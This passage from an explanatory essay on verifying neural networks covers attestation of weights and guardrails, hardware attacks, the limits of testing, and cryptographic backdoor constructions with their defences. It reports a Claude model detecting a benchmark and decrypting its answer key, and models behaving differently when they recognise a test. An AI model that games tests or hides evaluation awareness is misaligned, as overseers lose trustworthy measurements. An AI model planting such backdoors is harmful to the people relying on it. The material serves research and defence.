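Existing hardware and software attestation methods work for neural networks, because the weights are stored in a file that can be hashed like any other. The small network that sorts two numbers had the weights 1 and −1. Changing the 1 to 0.9 changes the hash completely, so a verifier with the original hash would detect the change. But both hashes look like random strings and do not show which network sorts correctly. If the supplier had published the hash of the faulty file, the faulty network would pass attestation and still turn 5, 2 into 2.5, 4.5. Changing the 1 to 1.0000001 would also change the hash, while hardly affecting the outputs.

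The verifier must check that the signed statement covers the weights. A trusted execution environment usually hashes the code it starts with, but a large model may load afterwards. In that case, the starting code has to hash the weights as it reads them and either refuse an unexpected file or report the hash. Other parts of the system matter too, because a language model may answer differently if an operator changes the instructions placed before each user's question, even with the same weights.

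Bicakci's proposal covers these parts for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The agency wants to keep the model and scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them, but a rejected applicant may want evidence that the agency used the model and rules it announced. For each application, the system produces a signed record that links the time and the model's report to hashes of the original file, the cleaned-up text given to the model, the model itself, and the rules. An appeals board can check this record without seeing the weights. Bicakci states explicitly that the record doesn't certify a good decision. If the model is biased against short proposals, the signatures will still be valid, so the agency also needs separate audits and human reviewers.

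A hash also doesn't show what data went into training. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes how a supplier can demonstrate a property of the data, such as the proportion of records about women, without revealing the records. A customer with similar data trains many models on sets with different proportions. She then trains a classifier to recognise the required proportion from the weights in a model's first layer, and applies it to the supplier's model. Because the classifier makes mistakes, the paper adds a slower cryptographic check for suppliers who appeal a rejection, or for random checks on those who passed. Two independent servers measure the proportion and retrain the model together, though neither can read the data alone. Even if the proportion is right, the customer doesn't know whether the model will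 be accurate for the people it's used on.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

The developer of an AI agent, a language model that can use tools and carry out tasks, may claim that a guardrail screens everything the agent does. A guardrail is a program that blocks unsafe requests or replies, and users can't see whether it's switched on. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer can use attestation to prove that the guardrail ran while keeping the agent secret.

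The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a trusted execution environment, along with a wrapper program that controls all of the agent's inputs and outputs. The hardware hashes this code, and the developer then loads the private agent. For each reply, the hardware signs the code's hash and a hash of the user's message and the reply. The user can build the public code herself, compute its hash, and compare it with the signed one.

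Jin and colleagues tested their system by altering a line of the guardrail in 10 trials, a byte of the signed statement in 100, and the agent's reply in another 100. Verification detected every alteration. Running in the protected environment made the guardrails and the agent's replies 25 to 38 percent slower, and each signed statement added about a tenth of a second. The server they needed cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times as much as a basic server that could run the agent without protection.

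The guardrails were much less reliable than the proof that they had run. One safety model, Llama Guard 3, flagged only 54 percent of the unsafe examples in the test set. A user could therefore receive a valid proof for an unsafe reply that the guardrail had examined and passed. A dishonest developer could also study the guardrail's public code to look for harmful replies that get through. If the private agent could run commands inside the protected environment, it might bypass the guardrail. To prevent this, Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only text instructions, not executable code. They warn that a proof of guardrail should not be presented as a proof of safety.

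In the experiments, both Llama Guard 3 and the agent's own model, GPT-5.1, ran on outside services. The signed hash could therefore show exactly how the protected code called those services, but not which weights they used to answer. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust the services.

### Attacks on the signing hardware

All these schemes fail if an attacker obtains the private key or can interfere with the hashing, because she could then forge evidence, as Birkholz and colleagues point out. The forged reply would contain the right nonce, the approved hash and a valid signature, so it would pass every check the hospital makes.

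An operator who has the server in his own building can attack it in more ways than a remote hacker can. In 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access could break the protection of widely used trusted execution environments from Intel and AMD by fitting an inexpensive device between a server's processor and its memory. In some of these attacks they recovered keys that sign attestation evidence, which would let an attacker forge that evidence for a program running outside any protected environment. Manufacturers generally say that their products aren't designed to withstand such attacks, and Kiri and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their claims for VECODI.

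The design by Suh and colleagues assumed that an attacker could tamper with outside memory, and it checked that each value was the latest one stored. Several later server designs dropped part of this check to protect large memories quickly, which helped make the 2025 attacks possible. Restoring full checks would probably slow servers down. Mathematical proofs of a model's computation would remove the need to trust the hardware, but Bicakci considers that they take too much computation for large language models at present.

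Attestation is therefore good evidence against malware and remote intruders but weaker evidence against a dishonest operator, whom the hospital had most reason to worry about. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier can choose to trust only particular machines, such as those in a physically secure place. Keeping the server on the hospital's own premises solves much of the problem, but if the hospital rents the server, it has to trust whoever controls access to the building.

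## What passed tests show about a neural network

Attestation can confirm that a server has loaded a particular file of weights, but a customer still has to find out whether those weights do the job. Usually, a developer tests them by setting some examples aside before training, running the finished network on those examples, and publishing the share it gets right. This method comes from ordinary software and relies on assumptions that are all less safe for learned weights: that somebody knows the right answers, that a program treats similar inputs alike, that the test resembles real use, and that the program can't prepare for the test or detect it.

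### Right answers without a specification

The specification of sorting covers every possible list, but nobody has written a comparable rule for which grids of pixels show a pedestrian. Instead, people label pictures one at a time, and only human judgement settles what the network should return for the next picture. Sometimes even experts can't supply a label. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) points out that a security professional has trouble telling whether a program file is malicious without running it. When a network summarizes a letter, a tester may have only readers' ratings to judge the summary by, and two careful readers may prefer different summaries.

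Metamorphic relations, which compare a program's answers with each other, partly solved this problem. Christian Murphy, Gail Kaiser and their colleagues at Columbia University applied them to machine-learning programs in 2008. In 2011, Xiaoyuan Xie, Murphy, Kaiser and others used them to test two standard classifiers. One was *k*-nearest neighbours, which labels a new item by finding the *k* most similar training examples and taking their most common label. If a tester adds 10 to every measurement in both the training examples and the new item, the distances between items don't change, so the label must not change either. Xie and colleagues also planted faults in the programs and found that good accuracy on held-out examples did not reliably show that the code was correct.

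These relations followed from the algorithm, which a person had specified, so a violation proved that the code was wrong. Relations for a language model have a weaker basis. For example, users want a paraphrased review to get the same verdict as the original, but the model's design does not guarantee this.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) collected 191 such relations from earlier research and used 36 of them in 561,297 tests on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2, all now outdated. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), which describes the same project, reports an average failure rate of 18 percent, with rates of up to 80 percent for individual relations.

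The 18 percent isn't an error rate, because a model passes if it gives the same wrong answer to both versions. A model can also fail without making a mistake, since a small change of wording may change the meaning. "The hotel looked cheap" is a complaint, while "the hotel looked inexpensive" may be praise, so a model that gives them different verdicts may well be right. The 2025 paper calls these false alarms a major challenge. A person can judge each doubtful pair, but the method was meant to save that labour.

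### Similar inputs and neuron coverage

A tester who tries an order of 50 items and assumes that 51 would work too can check that assumption against the program's code. The code probably contains a line that compares the quantity with 1 and 999, after which every valid quantity takes the same branch. She can also measure code coverage, the share of lines or branches that her tests have run, because any branch they haven't run may contain errors.

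A neural network puts every input through the same multiplications and additions. Pei and colleagues found that ten random inputs ran every line of code in each of the 15 networks they tested. In one of their examples, a network that steers a car correctly turned left on one picture of a road but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. A tester would have put the two pictures in the same class.

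The step that replaces negative results with zero acts as a kind of branch, since each neuron (a unit that computes one such result) is either on or off. The two-number sorting network has one of these neurons, so a tester can check its two cases separately. But one small digit-reading network in the same study had 268 neurons. If each could be on or off independently, there would be 2²⁶⁸ combinations, or about 5 × 10⁸⁰. Many of these can't occur, but the rest are still far too many to test one by one.

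Pei and colleagues proposed a cruder measure. A network's neuron coverage is the share of its neurons whose output exceeds a threshold *t* on at least one test input:

coverage = (neurons that exceed *t* at least once) / (all neurons).

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. If four of six neurons exceed 0 but only one exceeds 0.75, coverage is 67 percent at the lower threshold and 17 percent at the higher one. The ten random inputs that ran all of the code never covered more than 34 percent of the neurons at a threshold of 0.75.

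The tool DeepXplore uses this measure to search for faults. It starts from an input on which several networks agree, then repeatedly calculates small changes meant to make one network change its answer while the others keep theirs, and to activate an inactive neuron. It allows only realistic changes, such as different lighting. Because this is differential testing, nobody has to label the pictures. From 2,000 starting inputs, the tool found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each network.

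The disagreements are good evidence that the networks had faults, but weaker evidence that coverage helped find them. In three trials on handwritten digits, adding the coverage goal made the altered pictures more varied but reduced the number of disagreements, from 871 to 776 in the first trial. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the disagreements were more likely found through the deliberate search for errors than through coverage.

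Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on a larger scale in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took two standard methods for altering pictures so that a network misreads them, and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. They varied the strength of this reward to produce 2,095 test suites of 100 pictures each for eight networks. Using four thresholds, they calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of pictures the network got wrong for each combination of network, method and threshold. Of the 64 correlations, only two were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the pictures look less natural.

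The altered pictures fooled the networks 65 percent of the time on average when the search had no reward for coverage, and only 35 percent with the strongest reward. Some of that drop may come from using one search for two goals. Harel-Canada and colleagues claim only a lack of correlation and don't call the measure useless. But their results are strong evidence against using coverage as a target, as DeepXplore did.

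Researchers have since proposed more refined measures, with mixed success. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined a leading one from 2023, which is based on how widely each neuron's outputs vary. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 and −10 on two tests, giving a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so coverage falls even though more tests were run. The measure was designed to ignore any test that lowers the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same pictures changed the score by up to 10.42 percent.

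Kim and colleagues still think coverage is worth improving. They also note that the field has no comprehensive collection of real faults for comparing the measures, and that most studies have used artificially altered pictures instead. A tester can tell from low neuron coverage that her inputs leave much of a network inactive, but nobody has established that high coverage makes the network more trustworthy.

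### What a test score means

A statistical argument is more reliable because it requires no assumption about how the network works inside. Let *p* be the network's true accuracy, the chance that it is right on an input drawn at random from the same source as the test set. If it gets *S* of *n* independent test inputs right, its score is *S*/*n*. In 1963 Wassily Hoeffding published a bound on how far such a score is likely to be from *p*.

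To derive it, let *X* be 1 if the network is right on one input and 0 if it is wrong, and write exp(*z*) for *e* to the power *z*. For any positive number *t*, the score exceeds *p* by at least ε exactly when exp(*t*(*S* − *np*)) is at least exp(*tn*ε). A positive quantity whose average is *A* reaches *B* or more with probability at most *A*/*B*. Since the inputs are independent, the average of exp(*t*(*S* − *np*)) is the *n*th power of the average of exp(*t*(*X* − *p*)).

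That single-input average is at most exp(*t*²/8). Its logarithm is 0 at *t* = 0 and has zero slope there, and its second derivative is always the variance of some quantity that is either 0 or 1, which can't exceed 1/4. So the chance that the score is too high by ε or more is at most

exp(−*tn*ε + *nt*²/8).

This is smallest at *t* = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2*n*ε²). The same argument covers scores that are too low, which doubles the total:

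P(|*S*/*n* − *p*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2*n*ε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95 percent confidence, gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2*n*). With *n* = 10,000, ε is about 0.0136, or 1.4 percentage points, so a network that scores 95 percent on 10,000 examples has a true accuracy between about 93.6 and 96.4 percent. This margin is wide because the bound must hold for every possible *p*. For accuracies near 95 percent, a more specialized calculation gives a margin of about 0.4 points.

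The developer must also choose the weights before she sees the scores. If she tests 1,000 versions of a network on the same examples and publishes the best result, the margin of error must be 2.3 points, because it has to cover all 1,000 scores, any of which could be off by chance.

Hoeffding's bound, like the 3/*n* bound, applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test set. A network tested on photographs from sunny California has no guaranteed accuracy in a Norwegian winter, no matter how many photographs the developer used. The bound also gives little information about rare inputs. If the network fails on a kind of scene that makes up one in 100,000 inputs, a test set of 10,000 has about a 90 percent chance of containing no such scene, and the failures lower the true accuracy by only a thousandth of a percentage point. A fleet of cars that processes a million scenes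 a day would encounter about ten of them daily.

Good average performance on random inputs gives no protection against someone who chooses inputs on purpose. Harel-Canada and colleagues' altered pictures fooled networks that usually classified ordinary pictures correctly, because the attack calculated which pixels to change. Random sampling would almost never produce such a picture or the trigger for a planted backdoor.

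### Questions the model has seen before

Language models learn from internet text, which includes many test questions and their answers. If a model has trained on these questions, a problem called contamination, a correct answer may show only that it has memorised the text. Suppose 200 of a test's 1,000 questions have leaked, and a model gets all of those right but only 60 percent of the others. It scores 68 percent. A larger test with the same share of leaked questions would give the same inflated score with a smaller margin of error. Hoeffding's bound doesn't apply, because the model's weights depend on the test inputs.

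A model that can search the web can also find the answers during the test. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure facts online. The Hans India's *Claude AI Learns to Outsmart Its Own Tests, Raising Fresh Ethics Questions* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that a question came from BrowseComp, then found the encrypted answer key and decrypted it.

Anthropic later corrected its published scores. For a version in which several copies of the model work together, an improved screening method flagged 11 problems with unintended solutions. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and ran those problems again, and the model still solved eight. The score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. The leaks barely changed this score, but the correction covers only those that the company's screening detected while the test ran. It doesn't measure how many of the answers were in the model's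 training data.

Test writers can prevent this kind of memorisation by writing new questions after training ends or by keeping questions secret, but neither method stops a model from detecting that it is being tested.

### Models that recognise a test

Language models can detect tests without being programmed to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. A 2025 study by Needham and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked which were which. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.95 on transcripts in which a model used tools to carry out a task. All the models guessed "test" too often.

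If a model can distinguish test inputs from real ones, the two can't come from the same distribution, so Hoeffding's bound doesn't carry over to real use. But a model that can distinguish them when asked may not do so while performing the task. To find out, most developers have another model read the reasoning the first model writes before answering, and count how often that reasoning refers to being tested.

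Counting how often a model's reasoning mentions being tested can mislead. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 11.0 percent of cases, and its successor, Opus 4.6, in 2.3 percent. But when the institute asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent. A developer who had read only the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model recognized tests less often.

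Researchers have therefore looked inside the networks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal values of six models. For each model, it separated test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5. The classifier may have detected differences in wording that don't affect what the model does.

Donnelly and colleagues tested whether such methods can detect a model's unspoken awareness that it is being tested. They trained a model to add the sign § to its answer whenever it treated a prompt as a test, but not to mention this in its reasoning. They then applied three families of detection methods to the model's internal values, without letting the methods use the sign. None could reliably predict when the sign would appear. The model was an artificial case and relied mostly on obvious cues. It marked 99.7 percent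 of the questions from one multiple-choice exam but only 5 percent of the requests in one well-known safety test. Since the methods failed even on this model, they probably can't yet rule out unspoken awareness in commercial models.

A model that recognises a test may behave the same, better or worse. Recognising tests seems to have improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model pointed out the test or refused to go along with it about 13 percent of the time. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns connected with fake or suspicious content, the model misbehaved more in some cases, though it still behaved at least as well as earlier models.

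Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested whether six models from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, heed warnings during long tasks, and compared the results with similar situations in the records of real users. All six models did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, and that the models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones.

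Models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the gap. Models that correctly guessed that they should respect warnings succeeded 61.3 percent of the time. Those that thought they should resist malicious instructions hidden in the material succeeded only 22.8 percent of the time, presumably because they mistook the warning for a trick. In an experiment that supports this account, telling the models that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the right purpose substantially raised their success rates, and telling them the wrong one substantially lowered them.

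These are the most informative measurements so far because they include real use. However, Hsu and Arnesen could only roughly match test cases to real ones, and they studied one company's models on one kind of decision. The rates of spoken awareness are lower limits, and they don't show how often awareness changed an answer. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. A test may therefore rank models usefully even if it gets the absolute rate wrong.

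More realistic tests should help, just as driving on real roads exposed Volkswagen. But OpenAI warns that a test environment realistic enough for one generation of models may not be realistic enough for the next. Even replaying real conversations can fail, because the tester has to simulate the replies of any tools the model uses, and the model may detect inconsistencies in them.

### Ordinary programs are too complex to test fully, too

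A defender of testing can fairly reply that these limits also apply to ordinary software. Nobody can try every input of the triangle program, TimSort's users missed its fault, and high code coverage doesn't guarantee that tests find faults. The 3/*n* bound and Hoeffding's bound apply equally to both kinds of program. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and Dijkstra made the same point about software bugs in 1970.

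The reply is right about black-box testing, but software engineers rarely rely on it alone. TimSort's crash was plainly an error, and engineers could trace it to one step, fix that step and prove the fix correct. *From Untestable to Testable* observes that the cause of a language model's failure may lie among billions of weights that came from data the tester never saw. A developer can train the model further on the failed cases, but this may change answers that used to be right, because every input passes through the same weights. In an ordinary program, a fix inside one branch usually doesn't affect inputs that take other branches.

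These differences depend more on the network's size and task than on whether its weights were learned. The network that sorts two numbers is small enough to prove correct by hand. With the weights 1 and −1, it computes *u* = max(0, *a* − *b*) and outputs *a* − *u* and *b* + *u*. If *a* is no larger than *b*, *u* is 0 and the outputs are *a* and *b*, which are already in order. If *a* is larger, *u* is *a* − *b* and the outputs are *b* and *a*. These two cases cover every input, so the network always sorts correctly, apart from rounding error.

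*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reports proofs of this kind for components that learned their weights from examples. Each component works beside a language model that reads statements about family relations, and the component determines whether one person is another's ancestor. For any two people, it considers every third person as a possible link between them and counts the links that pass certain learned tests. It passes on only yes-or-no comparisons between the counts. This restriction makes the trained component equivalent to a finite table, and two finite checks on the table decide whether the component is correct for any number of statements.

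Mohsenvand trained the components on at most 16 statements at a time. The checks proved that all 23 components that had learned the task were correct at every size, and Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, confirmed the result for nine of them. Sampled tests could not have supported a claim about every size. The proofs were possible because ancestry has an exact specification and the design kept the component simple enough to analyse. The proofs assume that nobody in the statements is their own ancestor, and they don't cover how the language model reads the statements. If the model misreads "Tom's mother" as "Tom's daughter", the component will reason correctly from a false statement.

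## Backdoors that black-box tests cannot find

A network can fail on rare inputs by accident or because its trainer designed it to. Suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank tests it on old applications and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by altering a few unimportant digits, so it can sell guaranteed loans. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They prove that, under a standard assumption of cryptography, a malicious trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect from the classifier's outputs.

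### What the theorem claims

The paper defines a backdoor as two procedures. The first trains a classifier and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to alter any input slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer.

The backdoor is undetectable if nobody can efficiently distinguish the classifier from one that an honest trainer would have produced. Imagine a tester who receives either an honest classifier *h* or a backdoored one *h*′ and has to guess which it is. She may use any method that takes polynomial time. Her advantage is

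|P(she guesses "backdoored" when given *h*′) − P(she guesses "backdoored" when given *h*)|.

The tester's advantage must be negligible, meaning that as the key gets longer, the advantage shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of the key's length. Black-box undetectability requires this for a black-box tester. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because it requires the advantage to be negligible even for a tester who can read every weight.

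A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing inputs altered to trigger it doesn't help anyone make new ones. For example, someone who had bought a thousand altered loan applications, each guaranteed approval, still couldn't alter a friend's application to guarantee its approval.

The theorem states that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoor that is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is probably an example, since nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography would fail without them.

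### Why testers never find the trigger

The simplest backdoor is a password. The classifier behaves normally unless the last digits of an application contain a secret string. Black-box tests would not find a long random password, but anyone who saw one altered application could copy the password into another.

Goldwasser and colleagues replace the password with a digital signature, which trusted hardware also uses in attestation. The company keeps the private key, and the classifier contains only the public key. If part of an input is a valid signature of the rest, the classifier gives the answer the company has chosen. Otherwise it gives the original network's answer. A signature is valid only for the contents it was made for, so copying it into another application does not trigger the backdoor.

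Suppose a tester could distinguish the two classifiers by submitting inputs. The classifiers differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so she must submit at least one such input. Anyone could then run her procedure without the private key and find a forged signature among the submitted inputs. But forging signatures is infeasible in a secure scheme, so no such tester exists.

The best known methods of forging a signature in a typical modern scheme take around 2¹²⁸ steps, or about 10²² years at a billion steps per second. Choosing the tests more cleverly doesn't help. Boundary values and metamorphic relations direct a tester towards inputs where she suspects a fault, but any method that reached this fault would also be a method of forging signatures. Differential testing fails for the same reason, even if the bank could obtain the original network to compare with. Someone who could read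 the backdoored network's weights might notice the signature check, but still couldn't construct an input that passes it.

If the classifier passes 3,000 tests on randomly chosen applications, the bound of 0.1 percent on its failure rate is valid, and the backdoor adds practically nothing to the true rate. But the bound applies only to applications from the usual source, and the company's customers submit specially altered ones. Volkswagen's software misbehaved in ordinary driving, where researchers could measure the exhaust, but this classifier behaves properly in ordinary use as well as in tests. A loan officer who reviewed each approval might still catch a bad loan, but the bank bought the classifier to avoid that work.

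The bank might also train the network further on its own data to try to overwrite the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a malicious trainer can prevent this by rebuilding the network as three copies and using the majority output. A small change to any single weight affects at most one copy, so the other two still determine the output and the error stays the same. Further training relies on such changes affecting the error, so it leaves the network unchanged, though a bank that noticed this would have good reason to be suspicious.

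### How far the result reaches

The theorem describes what a malicious trainer could do, and it is no evidence that any model in use has such a backdoor. Honest training is very unlikely to produce a signature check. The backdoor also requires an input with room for a signature, which usually takes several hundred bits. A photograph has that many unimportant bits, but a short application form may not.

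The theorem also doesn't protect the backdoor from an engineer who inspects the weights, because the construction makes no effort to hide the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues do have a white-box result, but only for particular learning methods. One is random Fourier features, which trains a network with a single hidden layer. The trainer draws the hidden layer's weights at random and leaves them alone, so training sets only the weights of the final sum. For an input *x*, each hidden unit computes

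cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*)),

where *g* is the unit's list of random weights, *g*·*x* is the sum of each weight times the matching input number, and *b* is a random shift. The classification depends on whether the weighted sum of these cosines is positive or negative.

A malicious trainer chooses a secret list of numbers *s* and draws every *g* so that *g*·*s* is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *s* to an input then shifts the angle in every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses the cosine's sign. This reverses the sign of the final sum and changes the classification. Anyone who could efficiently distinguish these weights from honest random ones could also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of these problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

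This backdoor is easy to copy, because subtracting an original input from its altered version reveals *s*. The trainer cheats only when drawing random numbers, so even proof that the agreed training program ran on the agreed data would not rule out the backdoor, unless the customer supplied the random numbers or could verify how they were drawn. The paper has a similar result for another kind of network with one random hidden layer. Developers of large language models train all the layers, so neither result covers those models.

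In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) achieve white-box undetectability for any training method, provided that the developer obfuscates the network before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand, which a company might do to protect trade secrets. They assume a form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which ensures that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart.

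The backdoor adds a lock to the signature check. The lock is a string of, say, 256 bits, which the trainer generates from a secret 128-bit seed, and only a seed that generates the same string opens it. Nobody can efficiently distinguish such a string from a truly random one. Almost certainly, no seed generates a truly random string, because there are 2²⁵⁶ strings and only 2¹²⁸ seeds. A network with a lock that nothing can open always behaves like the honest network, so their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable. The obfuscated network with a working lock is therefore also indistinguishable from the obfuscated honest network.

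For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues hide the trigger in the wording of a prompt. They do this with steganography, the practice of concealing one message inside another, and assume that a suitable method exists. They describe their constructions as "purely theoretical" and leave practical versions to later work. Their proof does not cover the case where a customer receives ordinary, unobfuscated weights.

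Detection can still work against cruder backdoors. In many published experiments, attackers planted backdoors by adding misleading examples to the training data, which can leave statistical traces inside the network. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that such backdoors would probably not meet their definition of undetectable. But they also call the experimental work a cat-and-mouse game between groups that build detectors and groups that evade them. A clean result from a detector is therefore some evidence against the kinds of backdoor it was built to find, but much weaker evidence against one planted by a trainer who knows how the detector works.

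### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this that builds on self-correction, which recovers the answer for one input from a program's answers for random inputs.

They illustrate the idea with a program *P* that adds and subtracts numbers, wrapping round at some limit. *P* is wrong on 15 percent of its inputs, scattered at random. Suppose the numbers wrap round at 1,000 and a user needs 620 + 750, which should give 370, but *P* returns 912. She picks a random number *u*, say 410, and uses *P* three times:

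620 + 410 = 30

750 − 410 = 340

30 + 340 = 370.

The random number cancels, because (*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*) = *x* + *y*. All three steps are right in about 61 percent of attempts. The user repeats the procedure with fresh random numbers and takes the majority answer, without trying to find out which inputs *P* gets wrong. After 101 attempts, the chance that most of them were wrong is roughly 1 percent.

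This version works because the faults are scattered. A saboteur could instead make *P* return an answer that is one too high whenever the first number is 620. That affects only one pair of numbers in a thousand, but the first step would be wrong in every attempt, and nearly all attempts would return 371. To withstand sabotage, a self-corrector must choose its inputs so that each one, taken alone, is distributed like an ordinary random input. Then the saboteur can't make many of the answers wrong without making the program wrong on a large share of all inputs.

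### Conditions on the right answers

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* shows how a user can correct a learned model's answers so that they will be nearly the same whichever accurate model the supplier delivered, with or without a backdoor. This guarantee requires the supplied model to be accurate on average, which the user can check with an ordinary test, and the right answers to follow a suitable pattern, which she usually has to assume. The correction must also use fewer resources than training a new model, or she could train one instead.

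One suitable pattern is a linear function. Suppose a model estimates house prices from *n* measurements, and the right price is close to a fixed sum plus a fixed amount per unit of each measurement. The self-corrector for linear functions adds a random number to the input, but measurements don't wrap round as numbers do in modular arithmetic, so the result may fall outside the range where the model is accurate. The paper's method instead picks two random points on a straight line through the user's input and extrapolates from the model's answers there back to the input. If the model returns 16 at a distance of 0.6 from the input and 19 at a distance of 0.9, the answer rises by 10 per unit of distance, so the answer at the input is 10. The user repeats this with new lines and takes the median of the results.

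Extending a line magnifies small errors. If each of the two answers could be off by 0.1, the result could be off by 0.5. The magnification gets worse with many measurements because nearly all random points lie close to the edge of the allowed range. With *n* measurements, the chance that a point lies within a fraction *r* of the way from the input to the edge is *r*ⁿ, so with 100 measurements, half of all points lie in the last 0.7 percent. The two points are then usually far from the input and close to each other. For 100 measurements, the paper's basic guarantee requires the model's answers on most inputs to be 2,000 times more accurate than the corrected answer needs to be. But the method needs no labelled examples, and the number of times it runs the model doesn't grow with *n*.

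The method for polynomials is similar but needs more points on each line, and the errors grow much faster. For a polynomial of degree 2 in 100 measurements, the guarantee requires the model to be about four billion times more accurate than the corrected answer. A better analysis might lower that figure, but the paper shows that rapid growth with the degree is unavoidable in a closely related setting.

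The paper's remaining pattern applies to inputs made up of yes-or-no answers, written as 1 and −1. Any rule for such inputs equals a sum of products of the answers, each multiplied by a coefficient. For example, a rule that approves a loan if at least two of the answers *a*, *b* and *c* are yes is

½*a* + ½*b* + ½*c* − ½*abc*,

which equals 1 for "approve" and −1 for "reject". A rule is Fourier-heavy if none of its coefficients, apart from those that are exactly zero, is smaller in size than some threshold τ. Here τ is ½.

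To clean a model of this kind, the user runs it on many inputs and applies a known algorithm that lists the products with large coefficients. An accurate model gives the same list whether or not it has a backdoor, because a backdoor that affects few inputs can change each coefficient only slightly. The user then estimates new coefficients for these products from her own labelled examples and builds a new model from them, so the new model contains nothing the supplier chose.

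The guarantee requires the supplied model's error rate to be at most (τ/12)², which is one in 576 for the loan rule. More complicated rules can require a far lower rate. A rule that depends on 10 out of 1,024 answers can have coefficients as small as 1/512, and with τ that small, the model may be wrong on at most about one input in 38 million. By the 3/*n* rule, confirming this takes about 113 million tests without a failure. That much testing could still be worthwhile, because nobody knows a fast way to learn such rules from random examples alone.

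### Averaging over nearby inputs

Smoothing is a simpler defence that needs fewer assumptions about the right answers. The user adds different random noise to several copies of her input and averages the model's outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that this neutralises a backdoor if the trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that still works, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate on inputs without a trigger.

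Smoothing also fails if the attacker corrupts the model's answers across a whole neighbourhood of inputs. Suppose a tax office buys a model that flags suspicious returns, and the supplier has made it pass every return that resembles those of a favoured client. The model's answers to nearby inputs are all wrong in the same way, so their average is wrong too. Few returns are affected, so the model's measured accuracy hardly changes. Self-correction doesn't have this weakness, because it runs the model on inputs spread over the whole range. If most of those answers were wrong, the model would fail an ordinary accuracy test.

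### The distance to language

Language does not come close to meeting the conditions for removing a backdoor. The guarantees assume that every possible input is equally likely, but almost every random string of words is gibberish, and a model's accuracy in summarizing gibberish is little evidence of its accuracy in summarizing letters. There is also no known identity for recovering the right summary of one letter from the summaries of other, random letters.

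*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* shows that cleaning a model by running it on chosen inputs takes about as many examples as learning from scratch if the right answers follow no pattern, as in a telephone directory. Language does have patterns, so this result doesn't rule out a defence for language models. The paper leaves open whether a broader family of real tasks has a suitable pattern, and whether a defender could do better by reading the weights. For now, a bank that wants a language model from a company it doesn't trust has no proven way to remove a backdoor, so its best protection is probably to choose a different supplier.

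## Using known answers to tell which model is running

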